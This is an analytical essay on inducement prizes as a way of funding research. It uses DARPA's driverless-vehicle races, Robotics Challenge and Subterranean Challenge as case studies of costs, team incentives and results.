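# The DARPA Grand Challenge as a model of prize-driven research, and the challenges that followed it

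## Prizes and grants as ways to pay for research

An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for reaching a stated technical goal, whereas a recognition prize such as the Nobel honours past work. Governments have offered inducement prizes for centuries. The British Parliament offered one in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Napoleon's government offered 12,000 francs for a better way to preserve food for its armies, which led to bottled and then canned food, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Innovation Inducement Prizes* (2009). Inducement prizes became less common in the early twentieth century as patents and research grants took their place, then revived from the 1990s. The best-known modern example is the driverless-vehicle races held between 2004 and 2007 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research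 agency of the US Department of Defense.

Governments distribute most of their research money through grants and contracts rather than prizes. The three differ in who decides how to do the work, who bears the loss if it fails, and when researchers get the money.

| | Who chooses the method | Who bears the risk of failure | When the sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The researcher proposes it and the sponsor picks among proposals | The sponsor | Before or during the work |
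| Contract | Sponsor and contractor agree on it | The sponsor if it reimburses costs, the contractor if the price is fixed | As the work proceeds, or on delivery |
| Inducement prize | Each entrant | The entrants | After success, and only to winners |

Economists call grants "push" funding, because they subsidise the effort, and prizes "pull" funding, because they reward the result. Sponsors often combine the two, so a contest called a prize may also be part contract or grant. A sponsor can offer a purse, meaning the cash for the winners, and also give selected teams seed funding, which is money awarded by contract or grant before anyone knows the result.

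Prizes also differ in what ends the contest. In a first-to-achieve prize, the sponsor sets a threshold and pays the first entrant to cross it. For the Ansari X Prize, a private foundation offered $10 million in 1996 to the first private team to launch a craft able to carry three people to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A team claimed the prize in 2004. In a best-in-class contest, entrants compete on the same day or by the same deadline, and the best performance wins. A first-to-achieve prize rewards entrants for working quickly, but it needs a target precise enough to settle disputes. A best-in-class contest lets the sponsor state the goal more loosely, but the sponsor may pay for the best of a poor field unless the rules set a minimum standard.

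### What entrants and sponsors pay

For a team, entering makes sense when

*p* × *V* + *R* + *M* > *C*

Here *V* is the prize money, *p* is the team's chance of winning it, *R* is the value of the reputation the team expects to gain, *M* is the commercial value it expects from the technology, and *C* is what it will spend. The chance *p* falls as rivals join, but *R* and *M* depend less on the number of rivals, because a team that loses may still find customers for what it built.

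Running the contest costs the sponsor *K*, which covers staff, test sites, judging and publicity. If somebody wins, the sponsor also pays the prize, *V*. The programme cost is the total of these payments plus any seed funding. Accounts of prizes tend to give *V* and leave out *K*, although the Congressional Research Service warned Congress that *K* can be the larger of the two.

Advocates of prizes often point to leverage, the ratio of what entrants and their backers spend to what the sponsor spends. A July 2026 literature review by Challenge Works, a British organisation that designs and runs prizes, repeats the standard figures from case studies that Luciano Kay published in 2011. Teams spent over $100 million pursuing the $10 million Ansari X Prize, and about $20 million pursuing the $2 million purse of the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, a NASA-sponsored contest for rockets that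 take off and land vertically. NASA's own figure for the Lunar Lander Challenge was $12 million from twelve teams, though NASA gave it before the final round in 2009. The ratios for both prizes divide by the purse alone and leave out *K*, so they overstate how much teams spent per dollar of programme cost.

The entrant's formula helps explain spending on this scale. The 26 teams that entered for the Ansari prize spent an average of nearly $4 million each, while an even share of the purse would have been less than $400,000. Nobody would enter on those terms for the cash alone. Kay found that many entrants cared more about publicity, credibility and the market for the technology than about the prize money, and the winner secured a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic soon afterwards. The purse still mattered because it drew public attention, which made a reputation earned in the contest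 more valuable.

High leverage gets the sponsor more research for its money, but it may be a poor use of society's resources as a whole. Suppose a sponsor offers a $2 million prize and spends $1 million running the contest. Ten teams enter, each spends $1 million, and one wins. The sponsor has paid $3 million, but society has used $11 million worth of labour and materials, $10 million for the teams' work and $1 million for the contest. The prize is not included in that total because it only transfers money from the sponsor to the winner. If the sponsor had instead hired two of the teams at $1 million each and spent $1 million supervising them, the cost to both the sponsor and society would have been $3 million.

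Whether the other $8 million is wasted depends on how different the attempts are. Suppose each team has a 30 per cent chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one of two teams succeeds 51 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 97 per cent of the time. The extra $8 million raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points, which is worth it if the result is worth more than about $17 million. If all ten teams rely on the same idea, and it works for all of them or for none, the chance stays at 30 per cent and the extra money is wasted.

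According to Challenge Works, Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani analysed 9,661 online software contests and found that average performance dropped as more people competed, presumably because each had a smaller chance of winning. However, having more competitors improved the winning entry on problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, while making it worse on simpler problems.

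### The case for prizes and the case against

In 1999, when federal agencies had hardly tried inducement prizes, a steering committee of the National Academy of Engineering made the case for them in the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*. It saw four advantages over ordinary grants and contracts. Prizes could attract a wider range of people, because entering involves less bureaucracy than bidding for government work. They could also shift risk from the agency to the contestants, draw in outside money, and interest the public. The committee recommended only limited experiments to complement grants and contracts, each with an evaluation and a time limit.

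NASA's later contests illustrate the first two advantages. In 2007 an unemployed aerospace engineer won $200,000 for an astronaut's glove that met or beat the specifications of NASA's current one, and he then started a company to make spacesuit gloves. In 2008 sixteen teams brought working machines to a contest for digging simulated lunar soil. None met the winning standard, so NASA kept its $750,000. Its engineers still got to inspect sixteen prototypes, when the agency could normally afford one or two. Payment for results is most favourable to the sponsor in a case like this, because the teams paid for all the machines.

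The invented example above illustrates one objection to prizes, which is that competitors duplicate each other's work. The National Research Council raised several others in a 2007 study for the National Science Foundation, and the Congressional Research Service summarised them two years later. One is that competitors have a reason to keep what they learn secret at least until the contest is over, whereas scientists on grants usually gain by publishing. This secrecy reduces spillovers, the benefits that reach people other than the sponsor and the winner, such as shared methods or trained engineers.

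Another objection is that prizes shut out people without money. A prize pays at the end, so a team must fund its own work for months or years beforehand. This weakens the first advantage on the 1999 list, because a prize reduces the paperwork needed to take part but increases the cash needed, and a small firm or university group may find the cash harder to manage. Sponsors can offer seed funding, but they then have to choose promising teams in advance and take back part of the risk, both of which a prize was supposed to avoid.

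The Council also doubted that prizes suit basic research, or that they do as much as grants to train new researchers. A prize sponsor must be able to describe success before anyone has achieved it, but basic research produces many discoveries that nobody knew to ask for. The Council's criteria for a good prize topic follow from this. The goal should lie well beyond the current state of the art but be reachable in roughly two to ten years, judges should be able to tell fairly objectively whether an entrant has met it, and grants and contracts alone should be unlikely to reach it in reasonable time.

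A prize can set a clear target and still reward the wrong thing. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specification in 1993, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and the utilities never paid out the prize. Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes* (2012), treats the sales condition as a useful safeguard, since without it the utilities would have paid for a machine that few people wanted. Many prizes have no such condition. The Ansari X Prize, for example, rewarded a demonstration of feasibility rather than a product people could use.

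### When a contract is the better reward

Economists have studied which form of payment suits which research problem. In the standard early model, which Brian Wright published in 1983, the best choice depends on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. A sponsor that can estimate an invention's value and cost can set a sensible prize. If the work is routine and likely to succeed, the sponsor may as well hire researchers to do it. If researchers know much more than the sponsor about what is worth inventing, patents have the advantage because the market sets the reward.

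*Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2021) models a buyer, such as a government department, that wants an invention and then someone to produce it. The "contract" is the follow-on order to carry out the project, not a contract for research. An innovator first puts in effort that the buyer cannot observe, and more effort makes a valuable project more likely. Several firms, including the innovator, could then carry out the project, each with its own production cost.

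If the buyer can see the firms' production costs, cash is the best reward. The buyer pays a prize when the project's value passes a threshold and gives the production work to the firm with the lowest costs. More realistically, only the firms know their own costs, and whichever firm gets the work keeps some profit that the buyer cannot eliminate. That profit can reward innovation in place of a prize. A slight advantage in the competition for the work gives the innovator of a valuable project a real reason to try harder. It costs the buyer very little, because it changes the winner only when two firms' costs are almost equal. The buyer should therefore use the follow-on contract first and add cash only when the project is especially valuable. In the model, any cash should go to a single innovator.

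This is an argument for raising *M* before *V* in the entrant's formula. It applies to a buyer that intends to use what it gets, as a defence ministry often does, but much less to a sponsor that only wants to prove a point or start a field.

### The evidence that prizes work

A prize can have a winner without having caused the invention. Williams treats this as the central problem in studying prizes, because one has to estimate what would have happened without the prize, or if the same money had gone to grants. Her example is the Archon X Prize, which offered $10 million for a fast and cheap way to sequence human genomes. Several firms were already investing in better sequencing before the announcement, and the sponsors may have chosen the topic because it looked promising, so a winner might have emerged anyway. A prize may also bring an invention forward by some years, or improve it, without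 being the reason it exists, and either effect can be worth paying for. The number of prizes won does not show how much difference they made, even though sponsors had awarded all but a handful of the some 200 prizes on a list that the consultancy McKinsey compiled in 2009.

The best attempt to estimate what would have happened without prizes is a study by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas of the Royal Agricultural Society of England's farm machinery contests from 1839 to 1939, in which 15,032 inventions competed. The society announced a year ahead which kinds of technology it would reward, so the researchers could check whether patenting rose in those areas, and they found that it did. Among the better patents, those whose owners paid to renew them, doubling the prize money was associated with a rise of about 4 per cent, and one more medal with a rise of 20 to 21 per cent. The effect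 held in categories chosen by strict rotation, which answers the concern that the society was picking fashionable fields. The design is strong, but patents are an imperfect measure of invention, and the advertising value of a famous society's medal may not carry over to other trades.

Other prize-givers of the period did worse. By 1820 the French Society for the Encouragement of National Industry had paid out only about two-fifths of the prize money it had offered. London's Royal Society of Arts refused to reward patented inventions, so people with valuable ideas took out patents and the society rewarded lesser ones. A critical history of such awards, included in Challenge Works' review, found arbitrary decisions, bias and a lack of transparency. These failures deserve more attention than they usually get in accounts of the longitude prize, but not all of them apply to modern contests. Judging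 by stopwatch leaves less room for bias than judging by committee, and most sponsors now let winners keep their patents. *A Theory of Grand Innovation Prizes* (Galasso, Virag and Mitchell, 2017) gives a reason for letting them: the rules can specify only some of what makes a technology good, so the cash rewards what judges can measure and the patent gives the inventor a reason to care about the rest.

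Most of the evidence on modern prizes is about how to run them. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) used observation, interviews and surveys to study the Progressive Automotive X Prize, a $10 million contest for cars that could travel more than 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They found that much of what mattered was absent from economic theory. The organisers struggled to write a specification covering both measurable efficiency and vaguer qualities such as appeal to buyers. Entrants wanted publicity and skills as well as cash, and governing the contest was itself difficult. Because the study describes a single prize with no comparison group, it cannot show what the cars would have been like without the contest.

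Experiments on prizes have comparison groups, but they are small. For *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran a 54-hour software contest in Mexico with 184 people, some working alone and some in teams. They randomly assigned entrants to compete for either a single prize of $15,000 or ten prizes totalling the same amount. About a third submitted something under each scheme. Judges ranked the entries in the single-prize group almost 25 per cent higher for novelty, but the difference in overall quality was too small to distinguish from chance. The novelty result is based on only 42 submissions. Challenge Works attributes the gain to people who like taking risks, but Graff Zivin and Lyons found no evidence that such people did better under the single prize.

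Williams describes another experiment, in which Boudreau and Lakhani gave more than 500 programmers ten days to work on a NASA problem, and a $1,000 prize nearly doubled performance. This seems to conflict with the farm-machinery study, where medals did more than money. Both findings may be right for their own settings, because a manufacturer can use a prestigious medal to sell ploughs for years, and a ten-day programming task offers nothing comparable. A sponsor can learn little from either finding about a multi-year contest to build an expensive machine.

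In a July 2026 review, Challenge Works reported that the literature on prizes contains plenty of theory but little robust evidence from large modern contests. It acknowledged that only a few studies have convincingly tested whether the innovation would have happened without the prize, though those few found positive results. Challenge Works has run more than 100 prizes and has an interest in presenting them favorably, which makes this admission more believable. The Congressional Research Service had similarly told Congress in 2009 that there were few independent studies of how prizes compare with the alternatives, and even fewer of federally funded prizes.

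## The driverless-vehicle races of 2004 to 2007

DARPA could hold its races because Congress had given it prize authority, the legal power to award cash prizes for research with military uses. The law capped the prizes at $10 million a year and required an under secretary of defence to approve any contest paying more than $1 million. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it chose driverless vehicles in 2003, after reviewing the National Academy of Engineering's 1999 report on prizes and consulting military leaders.

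The topic suited a goal Congress had already set for the armed forces, to make a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered by radio might have counted, but DARPA's rules banned human control once a vehicle was on the course. DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, wanted to "take the technical excuse off the table", as he put it in Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, so that nobody could keep saying driverless vehicles were impossible. He did not expect the races to produce a machine the army could order.

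### The three races

For the first race, in March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. It received 106 applications and cut the field to 25 teams, then to 15 after trials at a speedway. In the race, Carnegie Mellon University's Hummer went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it disabled its sensors, got stuck on a rock and set its tyres on fire. Another team's pickup truck stalled on a hill after 5.2 miles because its builders had limited the accelerator to half its range.

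DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. 195 teams applied, 160 of them new. Staff assessed 136 videos of vehicles in action and then visited 118 teams, where they watched each vehicle make three runs over a 200-metre course with obstacles. They invited 43 teams to an eight-day qualifying event and picked 23 for the race. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave the teams the route as a computer file of 2,935 satellite-navigation points.

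Five vehicles completed the 132 miles, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Volkswagen, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, about 11 minutes ahead of a Carnegie Mellon vehicle. DARPA paid only one prize, $2 million to Stanford, although the Congressional Research Service later reported that DARPA had made first, second and third awards that year.

The rise in the longest distance driven, from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months, exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the 2004 route became much steeper and narrower after about five miles, while the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and had its worst mountain pass near the end. The improvement was still large, as all but one of the 23 finalists in 2005 went farther than the best vehicle of 2004.

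The third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, moved to the streets of a disused air force base in California. Vehicles had six hours to cover 60 miles while merging, parking and taking turns at junctions, in traffic that included vehicles driven by people. DARPA cut 89 applicants to 35 for the qualifying event; 11 reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won $2 million, Stanford $1 million and Virginia Tech $500,000, according to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007).

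The third race almost went ahead without cash prizes. DARPA's original authority to award them lapsed when Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2007, and the agency planned to hand out trophies instead, New Atlas reported. Under Secretary Kenneth Krieg then approved $3.5 million in prizes, as The Register (2006) reported that December. Eleven teams were already working under DARPA contracts by then.

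### What DARPA spent

Tether estimated that the 2004 race would cost about $13 million if somebody won the prize, according to Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004). Nobody won, so the race cost about $12 million.

DARPA reported spending $7.8 million on the 2005 race, on top of the $2 million purse. It kept costs down partly by reusing equipment bought the year before. The money paid for contractors, site visits, wildlife surveys, a radio network covering 500 square miles of desert, and 30 pickup trucks to follow the robots. DARPA's list of expenses does not include the pay of the roughly 100 government employees who helped, so the full cost was somewhat higher.

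In *Eyes on the Prize*, published the week after the 2005 race, Tweney reported a DARPA estimate of $22 million for "the Grand Challenge", including the purse. That is more than double the figure DARPA gave Congress for that race, but very close to the combined cost of the 2004 and 2005 races, which is probably what the estimate covered.

Unlike in the earlier races, DARPA also funded some of the competitors in 2007. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, put the money available at $24 million, half for the event and its prizes and half for seed funding of up to $1 million for each of 11 teams.

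These figures can be checked against spending records that DARPA released under freedom-of-information law, in a file dated 31 March 2026. One table gives the total budgets of 13 DARPA contests, including $21.0 million for "Grand Challenge" and $25.2 million for "Urban Challenge". A separate list gives the sums "obligated", or legally committed, for individual contracts and payments.

The individual entries for the Urban Challenge add up to $25.1 million, almost exactly the budget. Those for the Grand Challenge add up to only $5.7 million, and the earliest dates from July 2004, four months after the first race. The list must therefore omit all spending on the 2004 race and about $4 million of what DARPA said it spent on the 2005 race. The $21.0 million total is still credible, because Tether's figure and the report to Congress add up to $21.8 million.

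The entries also show that seed funding for the 2007 race came to $10.2 million, or 40 per cent of the total. DARPA signed contracts worth about $1 million with most of the 11 teams, but Honeywell's was for $663,000 and DARPA later withdrew half of Raytheon's.

| Race | Purse paid | Running the race | Seed funding | Programme cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | None | About $12 million | None | About $12 million |
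| 2005 | $2 million | $7.8 million | None | $9.8 million |
| 2007 | $3.5 million | $11.5 million | $10.2 million | About $25 million |

Altogether DARPA spent about $47 million on the three races, and only 12 per cent of it went to winners as prize money.

### What the teams spent

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, told Tweney that its 2005 entry cost about $500,000. If the team had cared only about the $2 million purse, entering would have made sense with a chance of winning above

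*p* = *C* / *V* = $500,000 / $2,000,000 = 25 per cent

If all teams had been equally likely to win, each of the 23 finalists would have had about a 4 per cent chance, and each of the 195 applicants about half of one per cent. Stanford had better prospects than most, but one in four would have been an optimistic estimate for a team that formed only in July 2004.

Thrun's figure also seems to cover only the money he had to raise. Volkswagen's researchers led the work on the vehicle, and the team had about 50 members, including students and employees of its sponsors. The Register reported that the most successful teams relied on donated equipment and built vehicles costing well over $1 million. At a cost of $1 million, Stanford would have needed a 50 per cent chance of winning to break even on average.

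Carnegie Mellon's Red Team put an estimated $3 million of parts and labour into its 2004 vehicle. This was three times the prize, so winning would not have covered the cost.

The other terms in the entrant's formula, reputation and commercial value, must have made up the difference. Stanford's main backers were Volkswagen, Red Bull, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, and Android, then a small start-up. A partner at Mohr Davidow said that even losing teams gained trained students, industry partners and contacts at DARPA. Thrun thought the novelty of the event had been essential to his fundraising, and said he could not have raised the $500,000 for a fifth race or a twenty-fifth. This is a problem for any sponsor that wants to repeat a successful prize, because the publicity that attracts outside money may fade with each contest.

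The teams in the first race may well have outspent DARPA, but probably not by as much as Tether claimed. He estimated that their research was worth at least four or five times what DARPA spent, or $52 million to $65 million. If the 15 teams that reached the start had spent it all, they would have averaged at least $3.5 million each, more than the Red Team, apparently the biggest spender. Divided among all 106 applicants, the total comes to roughly $500,000 or more each, which is as much as Stanford later raised to win, and some entrants had far less. One team had two members, and the leader of another paid for much of his truck with winnings from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

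### What came out of the races

Team DAD, a two-man team from Morgan Hill, California, produced one of the most influential inventions of the races. Its member David Hall wanted a better laser scanner, the sensor that most vehicles used to map the ground ahead. One laser could not cover both the nearby road and distant obstacles, so teams mounted several. If a knock misaligned them, the vehicle could steer into the obstacles it was trying to avoid. Hall fixed 64 lasers inside a single housing that spun ten times a second. In trials, the scanner detected objects the size of a person up to 500 feet away.

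Hall's truck covered only 26 miles in 2005 and finished twelfth, but his company, Velodyne, which had made loudspeakers, began selling the sensor to other teams. Five of the six vehicles that finished the 2007 race carried one, and so did Google's early self-driving cars. The contest reached someone whom a grant programme would probably have missed. Hall won no money in 2005, so the gain came more from the contest's demand for better sensors and the customers it brought together than from the prize money.

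Oshkosh, the truck manufacturer whose 15-ton vehicle finished fifth in 2005, demonstrated a driverless version of a military cargo truck to the army in January 2006. After the 2007 race, it planned further demonstrations for the army and navy. These were demonstrations, not orders for driverless trucks. Oshkosh already supplied the army, so it did not need a prize to get the military's attention.

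Teams in the races shared more of their work than the usual objection to prizes would suggest. In 2005, DARPA required every team to submit a technical paper describing its vehicle, sensors and testing, and it published all the papers. Carnegie Mellon's team had reported on its failure in the first race more than a year before the second. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson and Anhalt, 2004) described the team's route planning and software and listed the lessons it had learned. Teams kept ownership of their inventions and DARPA kept a non-exclusive licence, according to the National Research Council's *Innovation Inducement Prizes at the National Science Foundation* (2007).

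The people who took part probably mattered more than any device. The 43 semi-finalist teams of 2005 had over 1,000 members. When Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, Thrun led it and recruited other participants from the races. They included Chris Urmson, who had directed the technology for Carnegie Mellon's winning entry in 2007, and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and by late 2026 it was carrying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. Urmson left to co-found Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. Bryan Salesky, another member of the 2007 team, co-founded Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen shut down in 2022 after investing heavily in it.

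### How much credit the prize deserves

Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) published a retrospective in which Scott Wadle, its liaison to the Marine Corps, called the entrants' fresh thinking "the spark that has triggered major advances" in driverless ground vehicles. But the entrants also built on earlier research that DARPA had funded. The agency had funded a self-driving truck in the 1980s and had supported Carnegie Mellon's work on self-driving vans since that decade. It had also funded Thrun's work for more than eight years before he won.

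Advocates of prizes can reply that this funding had achieved little. According to Scientific American, more than a decade of military-funded research had produced "a few slow and clumsy prototypes" by 2002. Larry Jackel, a DARPA manager who had overseen some of the work, said shortly before the first race that vehicles could get through woods or thick grass but would not cross shallow puddles or tall weeds.

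Those prototypes and Stanley attempted different tasks, so comparing them does not show that a $2 million prize achieved more than years of contracts. The contract vehicles that Jackel described had to find their own way across rough country, while the racers followed trails and roads, with a navigation point every 237 feet on average. Their costs are also hard to compare. Some of the contract money had trained the researchers and developed the methods that the racing teams then used, and Stanford's $500,000 includes none of that money.

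The contest gave teams a reason to make everything work together, at speed, on a fixed date. DARPA described the 2005 race as largely a software contest, since every vehicle was mechanically capable of finishing. Stanford had a complete prototype driving by December 2004 and then tested it over many hundreds of miles of desert. A research grant for a better algorithm gives researchers little reason to build and test a whole vehicle in this way. The public result also changed what people believed was possible, which had been Tether's purpose from the start.

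The 2007 race is less informative about prizes because it combined them so thoroughly with contracts. Five of the six teams that finished had seed funding, including all three winners. The exception was a team led by the University of Pennsylvania. DARPA's managers told Kay that the funding helped some of the best performers stay in the race, particularly the smaller teams. But DARPA had chosen those teams for their promise, so their results cannot show how much difference the money made. Funded teams in 2007 had million-dollar contracts, and the prize money was in doubt for part of the preparation period, so their position was very different from that of teams in 2005.

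Kay also noted that the races were only a small share of the research DARPA conducted in this area. The agency took the 2005 prize money from a budget line that funded ordinary programmes for manned and unmanned military vehicles. It used the prize to supplement contracts, as the 1999 committee had recommended, so the prize's success is weak evidence that a prize could have replaced them.

Private companies then paid for most of the work of turning a robot that could finish a course into a taxi that could carry the public. Google started its project two years after the last race, and the industry spent billions of dollars over the following decade. Thrun and William Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's team, both said investors had made them lucrative offers in the days before the 2005 race, when neither had won anything. The contest had evidently made their work visible, but investors could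 also see that sensors and computers were improving, and some company might have tried driverless cars by the 2010s anyway. The races most plausibly brought the industry forward by some years and determined who founded it.

A better estimate would require comparing patents, papers or careers in this field with those in similar fields that had no prize, much as Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas did for farm machinery. DARPA's own evidence was more anecdotal. The agency told Congress that applicants to the participating universities' engineering programmes were citing the race, and that people who had never worked with the agency were sending it proposals. Some of these people would surely have gone into robotics without the race.

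The effort fell far short of Congress's goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015, although DARPA had said after the 2007 race that the technology made battlefield deployment possible within that timetable. In 2009 the army cancelled Future Combat Systems, the programme meant to supply many of the unmanned vehicles. DARPA had offered the racers prize money and publicity but had not promised a military order. In Che and colleagues' model, such a promise is the better reward when a buyer wants to use what it pays for. The larger market turned out to be civilian, and many of the best people from the races went there.

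## The Robotics Challenge and the Subterranean Challenge

DARPA launched the Robotics Challenge in October 2012 in response to a lack of robots able to help after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, according to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge*. The agency wanted robots that could enter a damaged building and use the vehicles, tools and valves that people use. Human operators would direct them remotely over a poor radio link. DARPA hoped that better "supervised autonomy", in which a robot works out for itself how to carry out an order, would let non-experts direct the robots.

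### Robots and a simulator at DARPA's expense

DARPA divided the entrants into four tracks. It funded Track A teams to build a robot and write its software, and Track B teams to write software only. Track C was for unfunded software teams, and Track D was for unfunded teams with their own robots. The software teams first competed in a simulation in June 2013. DARPA gave the best of them an Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics built for the agency.

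The simulation ran on Gazebo, an open-source program that the Open Source Robotics Foundation adapted for the contest with DARPA's money. Anyone could download it, so a team could enter without buying a robot. An unfunded team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute entered this way and earned an Atlas robot. At the first live trials in December 2013, it scored 11 points out of 32, the same as one of the funded teams. This partly answers the objection that prizes shut out people without money.

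The spending records DARPA released list individual Robotics Challenge contracts only for 2012. That year DARPA committed $7.0 million to Boston Dynamics and $2.0 million to the Open Source Robotics Foundation. Seven organisations received between $500,000 and $1.8 million each, presumably to build robots, and DARPA made ten awards of about $125,000 each, presumably for software.

### The 2015 final

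Twenty-three teams competed in Pomona, California, in June 2015. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Each completed task earned one point, and time decided ties, according to Asia Research News. Teams had one run on each of two days.

| Team | Robot | Points | Time (min:s) | Prize | DARPA funding |
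|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, South Korea | DRC-Hubo | 8 | 44:28 | $2 million | No |
| IHMC Robotics, Florida | Running Man (an Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 | $1 million | Yes |
| Tartan Rescue, Carnegie Mellon | CHIMP | 8 | 55:15 | $500,000 | Yes |

The three perfect scores came from very different machines. DRC-Hubo had wheels on its knees, Running Man walked on two legs, and CHIMP had four limbs fitted with tracks. Seven finalists used the same robot, Atlas, and their scores ranged from 0 to 8. Software, operators and luck with breakdowns evidently mattered at least as much as the choice of robot.

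Many robots fell, and a video of the falls drew 1.4 million views in its first month. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues) collected the teams' own explanations. All of the top six teams reported a major operator error that caused a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The robots moved too slowly for speed alone to topple them, but their operators were under time pressure.

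Small differences from practice also caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with, and a Japanese team's robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. Three teams had software bugs that extensive testing on replica courses had not revealed. The Atlas robot used by Atkeson's team ran for hours, or at most days, between failures, and its two forearms rarely worked at the same time. No robot used the stair railings, partly because planning movements with many points of contact is hard.

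No two-legged robot that fell got up again, and people often had to intervene. Atkeson and colleagues argued that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to rescue it. They thought that, of the teams that tried every task, only their own and Tartan Rescue would have got through both days without such help. This judgment deserves some caution, because both teams had ties to Carnegie Mellon and the reports were voluntary. The list of faults is more convincing, since the teams were admitting their own mistakes.

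The contest also let teams prepare narrowly. They knew what sort of door, valve and vehicle to expect, and most wrote a single plan for each task. Their operators had practised for months, so the final did not show that a non-expert could control a robot. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that none of the robots could have coped with the real Fukushima site.

Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* called for another contest. Gill Pratt, who managed the programme for DARPA, described the robots as "incredibly dumb" and "mostly just puppets", according to The Robot Report. The organisers still presented the final as "only the beginning of a future in which robots can work alongside people", in a statement carried by Control Design's *Republic of Korea, U.S. take top spots at DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2015). Pratt had said earlier that DARPA would provide a push and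 rely on companies to finish the job.

Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvements if DARPA repeated the contest, as it had with driverless vehicles. DARPA never held a second Robotics Challenge, so nobody knows whether disaster robots would have improved as much as the vehicles did between the 2004 and 2005 races.

### What the prize added

The Robotics Challenge cost DARPA $91.6 million, and the $3.5 million purse was less than 4 per cent of that. DARPA does not say whether its totals include prizes, but they almost certainly do. Its total for the Network Challenge is $40,000, exactly the prize it paid, and the itemised spending on the 2007 race matches that race's total only if the purse is counted. The 2012 contracts account for $18.1 million of the Robotics Challenge total, so the records leave most of the spending unexplained.

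*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov, Hackett and colleagues, 2017), DARPA's official account, describes the programme as a series of "prize‐based competition events". Most of the spending, however, went on contracts and equipment, with a prize at the end. The open contest added competitors that DARPA had not chosen to fund. Thirteen of the 25 teams that qualified for the final came from outside the United States, and one of them, KAIST, won. KAIST had scored only 8 points out of 32 in the 2013 trials, so a sponsor choosing teams on past results might well have passed it over.

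These teams may not have needed a cash prize to enter. Split equally, the purse would have given each finalist about $150,000, very little for a team building a humanoid robot. Reputation probably mattered more, as it had in the desert races. KAIST also had a commercial interest, because its spin-off company Rainbow built the winning robot (KAIST, 2015). Google bought SCHAFT, the Japanese team that led the 2013 trials, and the team did not compete in the final.

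### Searching underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, which ran from 2018 to 2021, teams of robots had to explore places that rescuers or soldiers might be about to enter. Satellite navigation does not work underground, and radio signals fade quickly, so the robots had to find their own way and often continue without contact. First responders helped to design the contest, according to *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO.

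DARPA planned three preliminary rounds. It held the tunnel round in a research coal mine in August 2019 and the urban round in an unfinished nuclear power plant in February 2020. The pandemic forced it to cancel the cave round for physical robots. The final, in September 2021, combined all three settings in a course inside a limestone mine in Kentucky.

The robots searched for objects such as mannequins, mobile phones, backpacks and pockets of gas. A team earned a point for correctly identifying an object's type and reporting its position to within five metres. In the final, each team had an hour to find 40 objects and could make only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. Only the human supervisor could communicate with the robots on the course.

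This design made it harder to train for specific tasks than it had been in the Robotics Challenge. DARPA kept the course secret, rearranged it after each practice run and added traps, including an opening that closed behind a robot. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) lists 86 days of full field tests in four countries. The team changed sites regularly so that the robots would not become too used to one place.

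| Team | DARPA funding | Tunnel, 2019 | Urban, 2020 | Final, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | Yes | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | Yes | 7 | 9 | 23 |
| MARBLE | Yes | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Explorer | Yes | 25 | 11 | 17 |
| CoSTAR | Yes | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | Only for the final | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | No | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Robotika | No | 2 | 2 | 2 |

CERBERUS, an international team using four-legged walking robots, tied with CSIRO at 23 points. The tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won $2 million and CSIRO $1 million. DARPA had to separate the teams because the prizes depended on rank, although the two systems were about equally good for its purposes.

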